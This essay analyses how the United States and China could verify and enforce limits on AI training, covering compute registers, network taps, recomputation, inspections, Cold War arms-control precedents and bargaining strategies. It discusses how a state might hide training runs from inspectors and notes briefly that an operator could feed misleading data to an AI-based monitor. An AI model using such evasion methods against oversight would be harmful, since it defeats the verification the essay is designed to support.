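The accuracy of the comparison depends on how well inspectors know the chips' efficiency. Suppose an operator with 120,000 chips says they run at 30% of their top speed when they actually run at 40%. The declared work then accounts for only three quarters of what the chips did. The remainder equals the output of 30,000 chips, enough for a secret run of 10^26 FLOP. The RAND paper lists estimating a job's best possible efficiency among the unsolved research problems.

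Network taps would provide much more detail. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya proposes taps that copy the data passing between servers and turn it into short fingerprints, called hashes. Changing the data even slightly would change its hash. The foreign inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed computer inside the data centre. This computer checks that the data matches the hashes and reports only whether the work was permitted.

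The operator cannot substitute a less incriminating record later, because its hash would not match the one the inspectors already hold. Cankaya wants the equipment to use existing parts, take weeks or months to install and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. These design goals have not yet been demonstrated.

Someone also has to interpret the records. Cankaya describes a prototype that uses a version of Claude to judge, from measurements such as power, memory use and temperature, whether the chips were training a model or running one, and how large the model was. An operator could try to fool such a system with misleading data, as people already do with chatbots.

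Training is becoming harder to tell apart from ordinary use because a model undergoing reinforcement learning spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks like serving customers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that current prototypes for separating the two would probably do little to slow training, since reinforcement learning needs little communication between servers. An agreement should at least count the computation used for these task attempts towards a run's total FLOP. Otherwise a developer could stay under the threshold by doing a little conventional training followed by a very large amount of reinforcement learning.

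### Rerunning a sample of the work

An operator could still supply a false record from the start. To catch this, inspectors can repeat a small part of the recorded work. Developers regularly save copies of the model during a training run. Inspectors could pick two consecutive copies, train the earlier one on the declared data and check whether the result matches the later one.

Inspectors need to rerun only a few records to catch a large violation. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, devotes 29,000 of them to an undeclared run, and hides this with false records. About 29% of the records are then false, and nine random samples would include at least one false record 95% of the time. If the undeclared run used only 290 chips, inspectors would need about 1,000 samples for the same chance of catching it. Both figures assume that the records cover everything and that rerunning a false record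 always exposes it.

The second assumption is difficult because computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. An honest operator's work might fail the test, and a dishonest operator could blame a real mismatch on rounding. Cankaya argues that inspectors can reproduce a result exactly if they know the type of chip, the model's weights, the software, how the operator divided the work between chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes a single number.

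Even a low rate of false alarms would still matter, because Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of workloads a day. One false alarm per million would mean several a day, and the two governments would need an agreed way to investigate them before anyone alleged a violation. Too many false alarms would also protect cheats, who could dismiss a real alarm as another malfunction.

Engineers have begun to test these ideas. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A second company, Lucid Computing, has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification equipment and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. The team chooses its own tests and publishes the failures. These experiments are useful, but they involve only a few racks, far less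 hardware than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

### Security features built into chips

Future chips could record their own work and sign the record with a secret key, which would make some of the external equipment unnecessary. Two existing features would help. Secure boot lets a chip run only system software that its maker or an inspector has approved. Confidential computing lets a program examine private data without revealing it to the program's author. The RAND paper predicts that chip features will give inspectors the clearest view, if engineers can make them secure.

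Nvidia's recent chips already support confidential computing. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers it good enough to start checking commercial models, but would not rely on it against a serious attack by the United States or China, because its designers never intended it to withstand one. An owner with physical possession of a chip can try attacks that a remote hacker cannot, such as extracting its secret key.

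Trust in the manufacturer is another obstacle. American inspectors would hesitate to believe a record signed by a Huawei chip, and Chinese officials would suspect an Nvidia chip of sending information to Washington. MIRI's draft adopts an estimate of two to five years for developing chip features that could resist attack by a government, and manufacturers would then need more time to build new chips or modify old ones.

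### Whistleblowers and interviews

Staff can reveal things that instruments would miss, including an undeclared data centre. A protected reporting channel needs no new technology. An agreement could let employees in both countries contact inspectors in confidence, but only about undeclared training runs, and could offer whistleblowers money or resettlement abroad.

The chance of exposure grows quickly with the size of a project. If each person who knows about a secret run has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 22% with 50 people and 92% with 500. If fear of the state reduced each person's chance to 0.05%, the chance of exposure with 500 people would fall to 22%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why whistleblowers would protect China from American cheating much better than they would protect the US from Chinese cheating.

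Interviews have the same weakness. MIRI's draft would let American and Chinese officials question researchers, with the researcher's own government allowed to oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct. A Chinese engineer would be unlikely to reveal a secret state project with a Chinese official in the room. Negotiators could ask for interviews in a third country, though a researcher with family at home might still keep quiet.

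### How the layers add up

The RAND paper lists six largely independent layers of verification: chip features, network taps, other sensors (such as power meters), whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify an agreement alone, and together they should make up for one another's failures. In practice, extra layers help most when they can detect the same way of cheating.

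Suppose network taps and recomputation would catch 99% of undeclared runs in known data centres. Suppose also that chip accounting, intelligence and whistleblowers each have a 40% chance of exposing a run at a hidden site in time. If these chances are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one of them would expose it. A country trying to cheat would use the hidden site, so its chance of being caught would be 78%, and better network taps would not raise it.

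In the earlier example of a limit on training runs, China complied if the chance of timely detection was above 40%, so 78% would be enough to deter it. But someone who thought China had an even chance of cheating, whatever the monitoring, would still reject the deal, because they required 86%. The 78% figure also assumes that the three checks fail independently, which is generous. A government that keeps its chips off the register will probably also choose loyal staff and a site that is hard to photograph, so the checks could easily fail together.

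### MIRI's lower ceiling

MIRI's draft aims to stop the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades, and so it sets much lower limits than a declaration rule would:

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| New training run | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
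| New training run | Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Cluster of chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule on clusters would affect few private individuals. Using 8-bit numbers at 50% efficiency, the chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would therefore be too slow for a banned training run.

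Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Under a ceiling at that level, people could keep using these models, but nobody could train another with as much compute. The ceiling would restrain Chinese developers as well as American ones, since DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that amount. It would be fairer to the United States in this respect than a threshold of 10^26, but much harder to police. According to the draft itself, clusters near its limit of 16 chips would be hard to find.

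The draft would phase in these limits, starting with confidence-building and transparency and adding restrictions as political support grew. One option in the draft is to find the chips in stages as well. Countries might bring data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. This would give inspectors time to prepare, but according to the draft it would also give governments more opportunity to hide chips.

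MIRI acknowledges other drawbacks. The world would miss out on useful AI, companies and financial markets would suffer, inspections might leak sensitive information, and a government could abuse its new powers to monitor chips and researchers. The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, though MIRI concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea. These drawbacks are reasonable if superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the figure MIRI builds its case around, but they are far too great for an agreement that only aims to prevent surprises.

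### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

The ban on research is meant to solve a problem that affects any limit measured in FLOP. As developers find better methods, they need less compute to produce a model of a given ability. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the amount falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP when two countries sign an agreement would become much easier to train in secret:

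| Years after signing | FLOP for the same ability | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 120 |

After one year, a developer could train the same model without declaring it. The two governments could lower the threshold by a factor of three every year, but after a little over four years they would have to detect runs of 10^24 FLOP, with all the difficulties of a low threshold. Faster chips would further shrink the site needed for a hidden run. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress.

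The RAND paper doubts that any agreement could keep a particular ability out of reach indefinitely. It treats verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand dangerous new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. For that purpose, a threshold can stay high and even rise with the frontier. Training runs that produce older abilities would eventually fall below it, but by then the defences should be in place. An agreement meant to prevent superintelligence could not let smaller runs reach it later, which explains why MIRI's draft also restricts research.

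Developers might also learn to spread a run over many sites with little loss of efficiency, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately assume in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A run of 10^26 FLOP could then use 100 sites with 290 H100s each. Each site would need 0.4 MW, no more than many ordinary buildings, so satellite images would be of little use for finding them. But the run would still need the same total number of chips, so a complete chip register would show that 29,000 were missing.

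Some dangerous work doesn't need a large training run. Researchers can test new training methods in small experiments, and companies can use finished models to do AI research. A rule requiring large runs to be declared would cover neither. MIRI's draft would address the small experiments by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in selected organisations. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

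The second is harder, because inspectors would have to know what a model was working on, not just whether someone was training it. The draft could largely set this problem aside in August 2025, because existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research very much. Companies have automated much more of their research since then, so the gap is now more serious. A network tap that recorded a model's inputs and outputs might help, but someone would still have to decide which of millions of conversations counted as forbidden research.

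### Whether a slowdown could be verified now

AI Frontiers argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown today without new technology. Each would send inspectors into the other's leading AI companies, where they could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. AI companies already keep most of these records. The inspectors could also question employees, walk through the data centres and use AI to search the files for anything suspicious. They could therefore enforce quite detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work on research unsupervised.

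Harack and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. IFP also calls verification technology immature and reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on it.

Much of this disagreement is about how much secrecy a country should have to give up. The Oxford report looks for methods that would be acceptable even in military and intelligence data centres, where neither government would let foreign inspectors read the files. AI Frontiers accepts that each country would see much of the other's work. IFP agrees that a reliable deal is possible now if governments will tolerate large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. It warns that without better tools, an attempt to slow AI development a little could stop it altogether.

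AI Frontiers is less convincing about hidden projects. Inspectors inside DeepSeek or Alibaba would see what those companies were doing, but a government planning to cheat could move the work to a military laboratory the inspectors never visited. AI Frontiers relies mainly on chip sales records to find such work, with satellite pictures and electricity use as a precaution. Those records are unreliable for smuggled chips and depend on Chinese cooperation for chips made in China. The claim that a slowdown is verifiable now is therefore stronger for known companies than for the secret state project that critics of an agreement fear most.

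Existing methods are probably good enough to begin with for a rule that runs above 10^26 FLOP must be declared. A register, site visits and a reporting channel would give the United States a fair chance of finding 29,000 missing chips, and if they failed, the United States would have given up little. A ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP would be harder to check, because the hidden site could be a single rack. Failure would also do more harm, because the country that complied would have stopped its own progress.

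Waiting for better tools would also make the checks harder. Companies install more chips every year, so the later the register starts, the more chips inspectors will have to trace. If the trend in the table continues, five years of better algorithms would reduce the compute needed to match one of today's models by a factor of about 240. The two governments could start the register first, then add network taps and recomputation as engineers prove that they work.

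To speed up that proof, IFP proposes a pilot data centre with every kind of check built in, and a contest between teams that each run a small cluster of chips. The teams would sign mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected or for catching other teams that broke them. Hardware for such tests might cost tens of millions of dollars. Negotiators could use the detection rates measured in the contest to replace the invented percentages that every calculation about cheating now depends on.

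## Letting inspectors in without giving away secrets

Two governments can want the same limit and be able to check it, yet still fail to agree because checking compliance also reveals other things. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. They ask why governments so rarely let the other side look wherever it likes, since doing so could remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for why arms control is rare.

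### Enough access and too much

In their model, one state might arm itself and another watches it. A deal has to meet two requirements. Inspectors must have a good enough chance of detecting cheating to deter it. They must also not learn so much that their own government would rather attack or out-arm the other state than keep the deal. An agreement is therefore possible only if

lowest chance of detection that deters cheating ≤ highest chance of detection that is safe for the inspected state

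In the earlier, simplified example of a limit on training runs, China complied if the chance of timely detection was above 40%, and the deal was worth 10 points more to it than no deal. Suppose the United States has a 20% chance of detecting cheating on its own, and inspections can raise that chance but also expose Chinese secrets. China loses the secrets whether it cheats or not, so deterring it still requires a chance of detection above 40%. But it will refuse any inspections that expose secrets worth more than 10 points to it.

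| Cost to China of each extra 10 percentage points of detection | Highest detection China would accept | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Yes |
| 3 | 53% | Yes |
| 5 | 40% | Only just |
| 6 | 37% | No |

In the last row there is no deal, although both countries would prefer mutual restraint. The first row reflects a surprising result in Coe and Vaynman's paper. If inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspectors would notice a violation at once, so the country that had kept to the deal would be no worse off than if it had never signed.

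The terms of an agreement affect how much monitoring it needs and how much inspectors must see. A limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because one hidden bomb matters less to a country that already faces 100 declared ones. Inspectors can check a ban on making nuclear explosive material by visiting a few large plants, but they might have to search many military bases to check a ban on turning it into bombs. A rule that very large AI training runs must be declared should likewise require less intrusive inspections than a ban on small ones.

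### Governments that refused inspectors

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman believe Iraq would have let the inspectors in if it had not feared for the regime's security.

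Democracies have refused inspections too. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had in stock. A British minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France, and inspections would have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to do so.

In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections anywhere at any time. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors could use the same right to study stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round, the United States asked for access to only one missile factory and designed a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type, without revealing the details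 of permitted ones. Negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they considered the checks sufficient.

These cases support the theory well, though Coe and Vaynman chose them. They note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but fear of inspectors did not necessarily cause all of that arming.

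### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the sites.

Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, explains that the United States first calculated its figure as one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such tremors a year in their country, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, so the United States wanted up to 20. Better research later allowed it to lower its demand.

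If there were 60 unidentified tremors a year, inspectors chose sites at random, and a visit to a test site always produced proof, the numbers would have made this difference:

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% |
| 12 | 20% | 69% |

Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, also objected that a quota of two or three inspections a year would in practice amount to one, because the United States would never want to use its last inspection and have none left for the rest of the year.

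A misunderstanding made the dispute worse. Dean discussed the number of inspections with a Soviet deputy foreign minister in the autumn of 1962, without an interpreter. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet side apparently concluded that the United States would accept two to four. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote in December to accept this "offer". Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that Dean had said eight to ten.

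President Kennedy also offered precautions against inspectors spying on their way to a site. He acknowledged that a suspicious tremor might occur near a secret defence installation, but said he did not fully understand why inspections gave Khrushchev such difficulty. One reason is that the Soviet Union, like Britain, was hiding weakness. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, it had greatly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver, and spies among the inspectors might have found out.

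In April 1963, Kennedy and British prime minister Harold Macmillan suggested spreading the inspections over several years so that unused visits could carry over. According to their letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Khrushchev wanted to settle the number of inspections before the procedures, while the West wanted to settle the procedures first.

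In July, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of three inspections. The American envoy Averell Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared the promise not to spy to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, Khrushchev replied that the cat would take the bacon as soon as that person looked away.

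The two countries and Britain then settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which covered only the tests they could monitor without inspections. Underground tests remained legal, and the United States began preparing a new series that August. The fear of spying was probably not the only reason they failed to ban all tests. Three weeks before Harriman's meeting, Kennedy had told the German chancellor that Khrushchev's real problem was China's opposition to a test ban, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, June 24, between President Kennedy and German Chancellor Adenauer* (1963).

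### Silos, fermenters and data centres

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American website on defence and foreign policy, applies this history to AI. It draws on a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how closely it is tied to other activities. Inspectors need more access when the two uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is used for many other things.

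| Site | Can outsiders recognise the forbidden use? | What else might inspectors see? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Usually, because it is large, fixed and distinctive | Mostly nuclear forces |
| Fermenter | Seldom, because it can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons | Valuable commercial processes |
| Data centre | The building is visible, but the work inside is not | Commercial products, research, intelligence and military work |

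Nuclear power is an intermediate case. The same enrichment plant can make fuel for reactors or bombs, but it is separate from most of the economy and the armed forces, so countries can admit inspectors without exposing much else. Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, considers AI a harder case in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) because a single model can both advance science and help to kill people.

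A data centre is easier to inspect than a fermenter in one respect, because a large training run needs thousands of chips, which inspectors can count without learning what every program does. But to find out whether a known data centre exceeded a limit, they might ask how its chips are connected, how heavily they are used and what data passes between them. According to War on the Rocks, the answers could also reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites serve national security and how a company organises its training.

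An AI equivalent of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty would cover only what each country can detect without sending inspectors to the other. For example, the two governments might limit the construction of very large data centres but not the work done inside existing ones. A secret training run in a permitted data centre would then be legal, as underground nuclear tests were after 1963.

### Which side would give away more

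The main risk for an American company is that inspectors would reveal its training methods to competitors. A Chinese inspector who saw the code, the mixture of training data or the records of failed experiments could save a Chinese developer months of work. The company could not take the knowledge back if the agreement collapsed. The United States would gain less from inspecting Chinese laboratories, because it is ahead and many Chinese developers already publish their weights and technical papers.

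China's secrets are more about its physical and military position. Records of breakdowns and idle chips would show how well Huawei's products work, and American officials could use them to decide which parts to restrict next. Inspectors might also discover that a commercial data centre does work for the armed forces. China could hardly hide a large building again once the United States knew its purpose.

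In general, Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a closed state. A country with a free press has already revealed much about itself, and if private companies own the relevant sites, inspectors are less likely to see military secrets. In a country that conceals its economic problems, corruption and military weaknesses, the same visit can reveal far more. If the United States and China each received ten inspections a year, the United States would probably learn more about China overall than China would learn about the United States.

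Inspections reverse part of the argument that agreements favour the less transparent side, because China would lose secrecy that the United States has already largely given up. During the Cold War, American officials wanted inspections partly because they thought their country's openness put it at a disadvantage. The Soviet Union resisted inspections because it did not want to lose the advantage of secrecy.

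The reversal is incomplete because American AI companies are much more secretive than American society. They are private, as in Coe and Vaynman's favourable case, but they guard their methods closely, and some work for the government. Unrestricted access to laboratories could therefore help China in the AI race even while it exposed more of China's military secrets. Counting chips would be much less risky for the United States because it reveals little about how to train a model. Critics are right to fear letting inspectors read research files, but that is a poor reason to reject a count of servers.

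Inspections would reveal more about China than about the United States, which also makes China likely to refuse them. According to Sullivan, the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, although it gave the United States no access to anything. Critics worry about an agreement that binds only America, but checks strict enough to satisfy them may well prevent any agreement.

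### Confirming a claim without seeing the data

Negotiators can reduce the exposure by requiring sites to disclose less. If a rule applies to training runs above 10^26 FLOP, inspectors may need to know only whether a run exceeded that threshold, not its exact size or purpose. One yes-or-no answer a month from each site adds up to 12 bits a year. The weights of a trillion-parameter model occupy about eight trillion bits, so nobody could smuggle them out through such reports. But a single answer can still be valuable if it reveals that a rival has just started its largest training run.

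War on the Rocks describes how limited reports could fit into an agreement to declare large runs. National law would require companies to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly run office would receive narrow extracts from these records and compare them with lists of chips. It would ask to visit a site only if the two did not match.

Such a visit could follow the rules of managed access, under which the host may protect unrelated secrets but must still help inspectors answer their question. In a data centre, staff might switch off screens and cover network diagrams while inspectors count the servers and check a random selection of serial numbers. If the host said one room was too sensitive to enter, it would have to offer other evidence, such as the room's power readings, so that it couldn't keep inspectors from incriminating evidence just by calling a room secret.

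Both sides must also trust the equipment. The inspectors must believe that the host has not tampered with it, and the host must believe that it does not contain a hidden transmitter. Both could supply identical devices built to an agreed design. The inspectors would pick one at random to install, and each side could take others apart to look for hidden components. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead describes equipment meant to work without a processor that both sides trust. It would sit where a data centre's clusters connect to the outside world and fingerprint everything that passes in or out. These fingerprints are only raw evidence, so someone would still have to check the work behind them.

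*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes repeating a small part of a training run in a separate data centre that both countries trust, and telling the inspectors only whether the result matched the record of the original run. The staff would have little contact with the outside world, and the building would strictly limit how much information could leave. The paper estimates that this is one to six years away. It also warns that even if a record matches, a different one might also have produced the model.

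Coe and Vaynman consider giving access to a neutral organisation that reports only whether each side is complying. In principle, this removes the conflict between transparency and security, but both countries would have to believe that the organisation was honest and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it. Iraq's experience gives some reason for doubt.

Cryptography might reduce the need to trust anyone. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. He hides them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat the test. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right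 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers he is convinced, but he still does not know which ball is which colour.

A data centre's operator would give inspectors a hash of its records, then prove mathematically that the training run in those records stayed below the limit, without disclosing the records. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, such proofs still required enormous amounts of extra computing in early 2025, and they did not hide a model's internal design. Proving that a few thousand meter readings add up to less than an agreed total would take much less computing than proving every step of the training.

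Confidential computing is more practical for large models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests using secure hardware to confirm that a training run met agreed technical limits and that the model passed certain safety tests, without revealing the exact figures or scores. Inspectors could also match every published model to a verified run, which would expose published models from undeclared runs but not models that were kept secret.

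None of these methods can show that the records cover every chip, so the two countries would still need the chip register and the search for hidden sites.

### Whether better monitoring defeats itself

War on the Rocks argues that solving one of these problems can make another worse. For example, the United States and China might begin with monthly yes-or-no reports. If American senators found these too vague and demanded weekly totals, the totals would reveal when Chinese companies start and stop their experiments. China could round them to the nearest 10^26 FLOP, but each report could then conceal up to half that amount. If the United States used AI to search the rounded figures for suspicious patterns, it would also learn more about Chinese research, and China would want to report less while the senators wanted to see more.

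The inspected country also has to consider what its rival might learn later. Power readings that seem harmless today could reveal secrets once a better AI system compares them with satellite pictures, job advertisements and research papers. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues more generally that new technology does not always make arms control easier, because information that proves compliance can also give a military advantage.

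War on the Rocks proposes filterability as the remedy. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A sealed computer that reports one answer and then erases its data would come close to this. According to the article, though, nobody knows whether such a system could withstand a determined government.

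The spiral is a danger, but it can be avoided. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory gave American inspectors enough evidence while exposing less than their original proposal would have. It worked partly because the negotiators accepted that inspectors would miss some violations. The US and China could likewise agree at the start on how large a hidden training run they need to detect, which would make it harder for opponents to keep raising the standard.

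Better satellites and intelligence also help, because inspectors then need less access. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in the 1970s, after satellites had improved. In the last row of the opening table, there was no deal because inspections had to raise the chance of detection from 20% to 40%, which would have lost China 12 points. If American satellites and intelligence provided a 30% chance on their own, inspections would have to add only 10 percentage points. China would then lose 6 points, and a deal would become possible.

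Before anyone signs a treaty, engineers can test whether secrets can be filtered out of the monitoring data. The contest that IFP proposes could include a prize for the team that learns the most about its rivals' research from that data alone.

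## Winning acceptance, enforcing the agreement at home and answering violations

Inspections that protect both countries' secrets would still be useless if China refused to sign, or if the United States did nothing about a violation. McGuire thinks China will not accept or keep meaningful limits as long as it hopes to catch up and does not fear American reprisal. He describes three ways to change that: widening the American lead, letting China catch up, or waiting for a disaster. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a fourth, in which the United States threatens to throttle Chinese AI and offers to drop the threat in exchange for mutual pacing.

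### Widening the American lead first

McGuire prefers "maximum pressure", in which the United States would stop Chinese companies from buying, renting or smuggling American chips, and from making their own with American technology. He expects this to widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. Chinese leaders would then see American models as a grave threat and make concessions to get even modest limits on them. They would also keep the agreement, because the United States could use its better models to detect cheating and retaliate.

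Anthropic makes a similar case for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It adds that companies in a close race feel pressure to skip safety measures and that governments hesitate to require them.

In mid-November 2026, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department adopted part of this programme. Foreign data centres now need a licence to rent Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 800 H100s. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that Chinese companies got two-fifths of their AI compute by renting chips abroad. McGuire welcomed the rule but pointed out that it does not cover data centres inside the United States.

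For pressure to work, Chinese officials have to believe that they cannot escape it by making their own chips. The research firm Rhodium Group tested this in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026. It compared strict controls with a policy of letting Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud companies:

| American policy | US compute as a multiple of China's, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
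|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict controls give the United States a bigger advantage in every column. But if Chinese factories do well, the advantage falls from 12 to five in three years, and a government that expected this might wait. A lot therefore depends on chipmaking tools. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* reports that China imported about 90 advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, China could approach American production of AI chips within a decade.

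Chinese officials would also have to believe that the United States would accept limits once it was far enough ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, reports asking people in Washington how far that was and getting no clear answer from any of them. A lead of two years might make American leaders more willing to slow down, or it might convince them that they did not need a deal.

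McGuire's plan would also leave the United States unable to punish Chinese violations by withholding more chips, because it would already be withholding every chip it can. McGuire wants export controls kept out of the talks, so China could not win relief from them by complying either. If China broke the agreement, it would risk losing only the limits on American models.

A wider gap could make China more dangerous as well as less cooperative. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the players who fell behind regularly turned to military conflict. This is weak evidence because players in a game risk nothing. But Rendall and colleagues note that real states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage.

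Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would happen over AI, partly because both countries have nuclear weapons and partly because leaders will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. McGuire's strategy weakens the second reason, since it works only if Chinese leaders take American AI very seriously. They would also have a nearby target in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

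The United States could lower this risk by limiting what it does with its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that this would serve American interests, because a preventive war would severely harm even the winner. It cites the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some ability to win a nuclear war.

### Trading a threat for mutual pacing

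Goldstein and Salib believe China will reject any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so they propose making refusal worse for China. The United States would prepare to throttle China's AI development, most obviously by cutting off compute, but would not do so if China agreed to pace together.

Such a threat works only if China expects to be treated differently when it signs. Suppose Chinese leaders think that joint pacing would cost them 5 points and that throttling would cost them 15. Let t be the chance that the United States throttles China without a deal, and u the chance that it does so despite one. Refusing costs 15t on average and accepting costs 5 + 15u, so China should accept if

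t − u > 1/3

The scores are invented, but the difference between t and u matters whatever the scores are. If China puts t at 80% and u at 10%, it should sign. If it is 90% sure of being throttled whether or not it signs, the difference is zero and the threat achieves nothing, however painful the throttling would be. American politicians who want the tightest possible controls regardless of what China does are therefore giving up this leverage.

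Recent American policy has made both chances hard to estimate. Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Two months later his administration paused several technology restrictions before a planned summit, according to Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026). A Chinese official could have concluded that the United States would not carry out a threat.

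VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that China's Foreign Ministry promised countermeasures against the November rule, saying it violated understandings between the two countries. If the ministry's complaint is sincere, Beijing now has less reason to believe that an agreement would protect it.

Throttling could also start a trade war before it produced a deal. On 29 September 2025 the United States greatly expanded its export controls, and ten days later China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. A Chinese trade scholar quoted in Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* called China's restrictions a reciprocal response, not an escalation. ChinaTalk's article on lithography suggests that a gradual restriction might provoke less retaliation, but it would also put less pressure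 on China to sign soon.

The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) rejects this kind of bargaining and, like Brookings and Carnegie, recommends keeping safety talks separate from trade. Keeping them separate would protect the incident channel from tariff disputes, but it would not give China a reason to accept a limit it disliked.

### Easing controls in return for restraint

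The United States could instead offer China the chips it wants. According to McGuire, Chinese leaders and AI companies have repeatedly called American export controls the biggest constraint on their AI development, so they should value relief highly. China would need to believe that supplies would continue for as long as it complied.

McGuire objects that this gambles American security on China's goodwill. Once Nvidia has delivered a chip, the United States cannot take it back. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes Rush Doshi, who worked on China in Biden's National Security Council, as calling the decision to sell American hardware "possibly decisive in the AI race".

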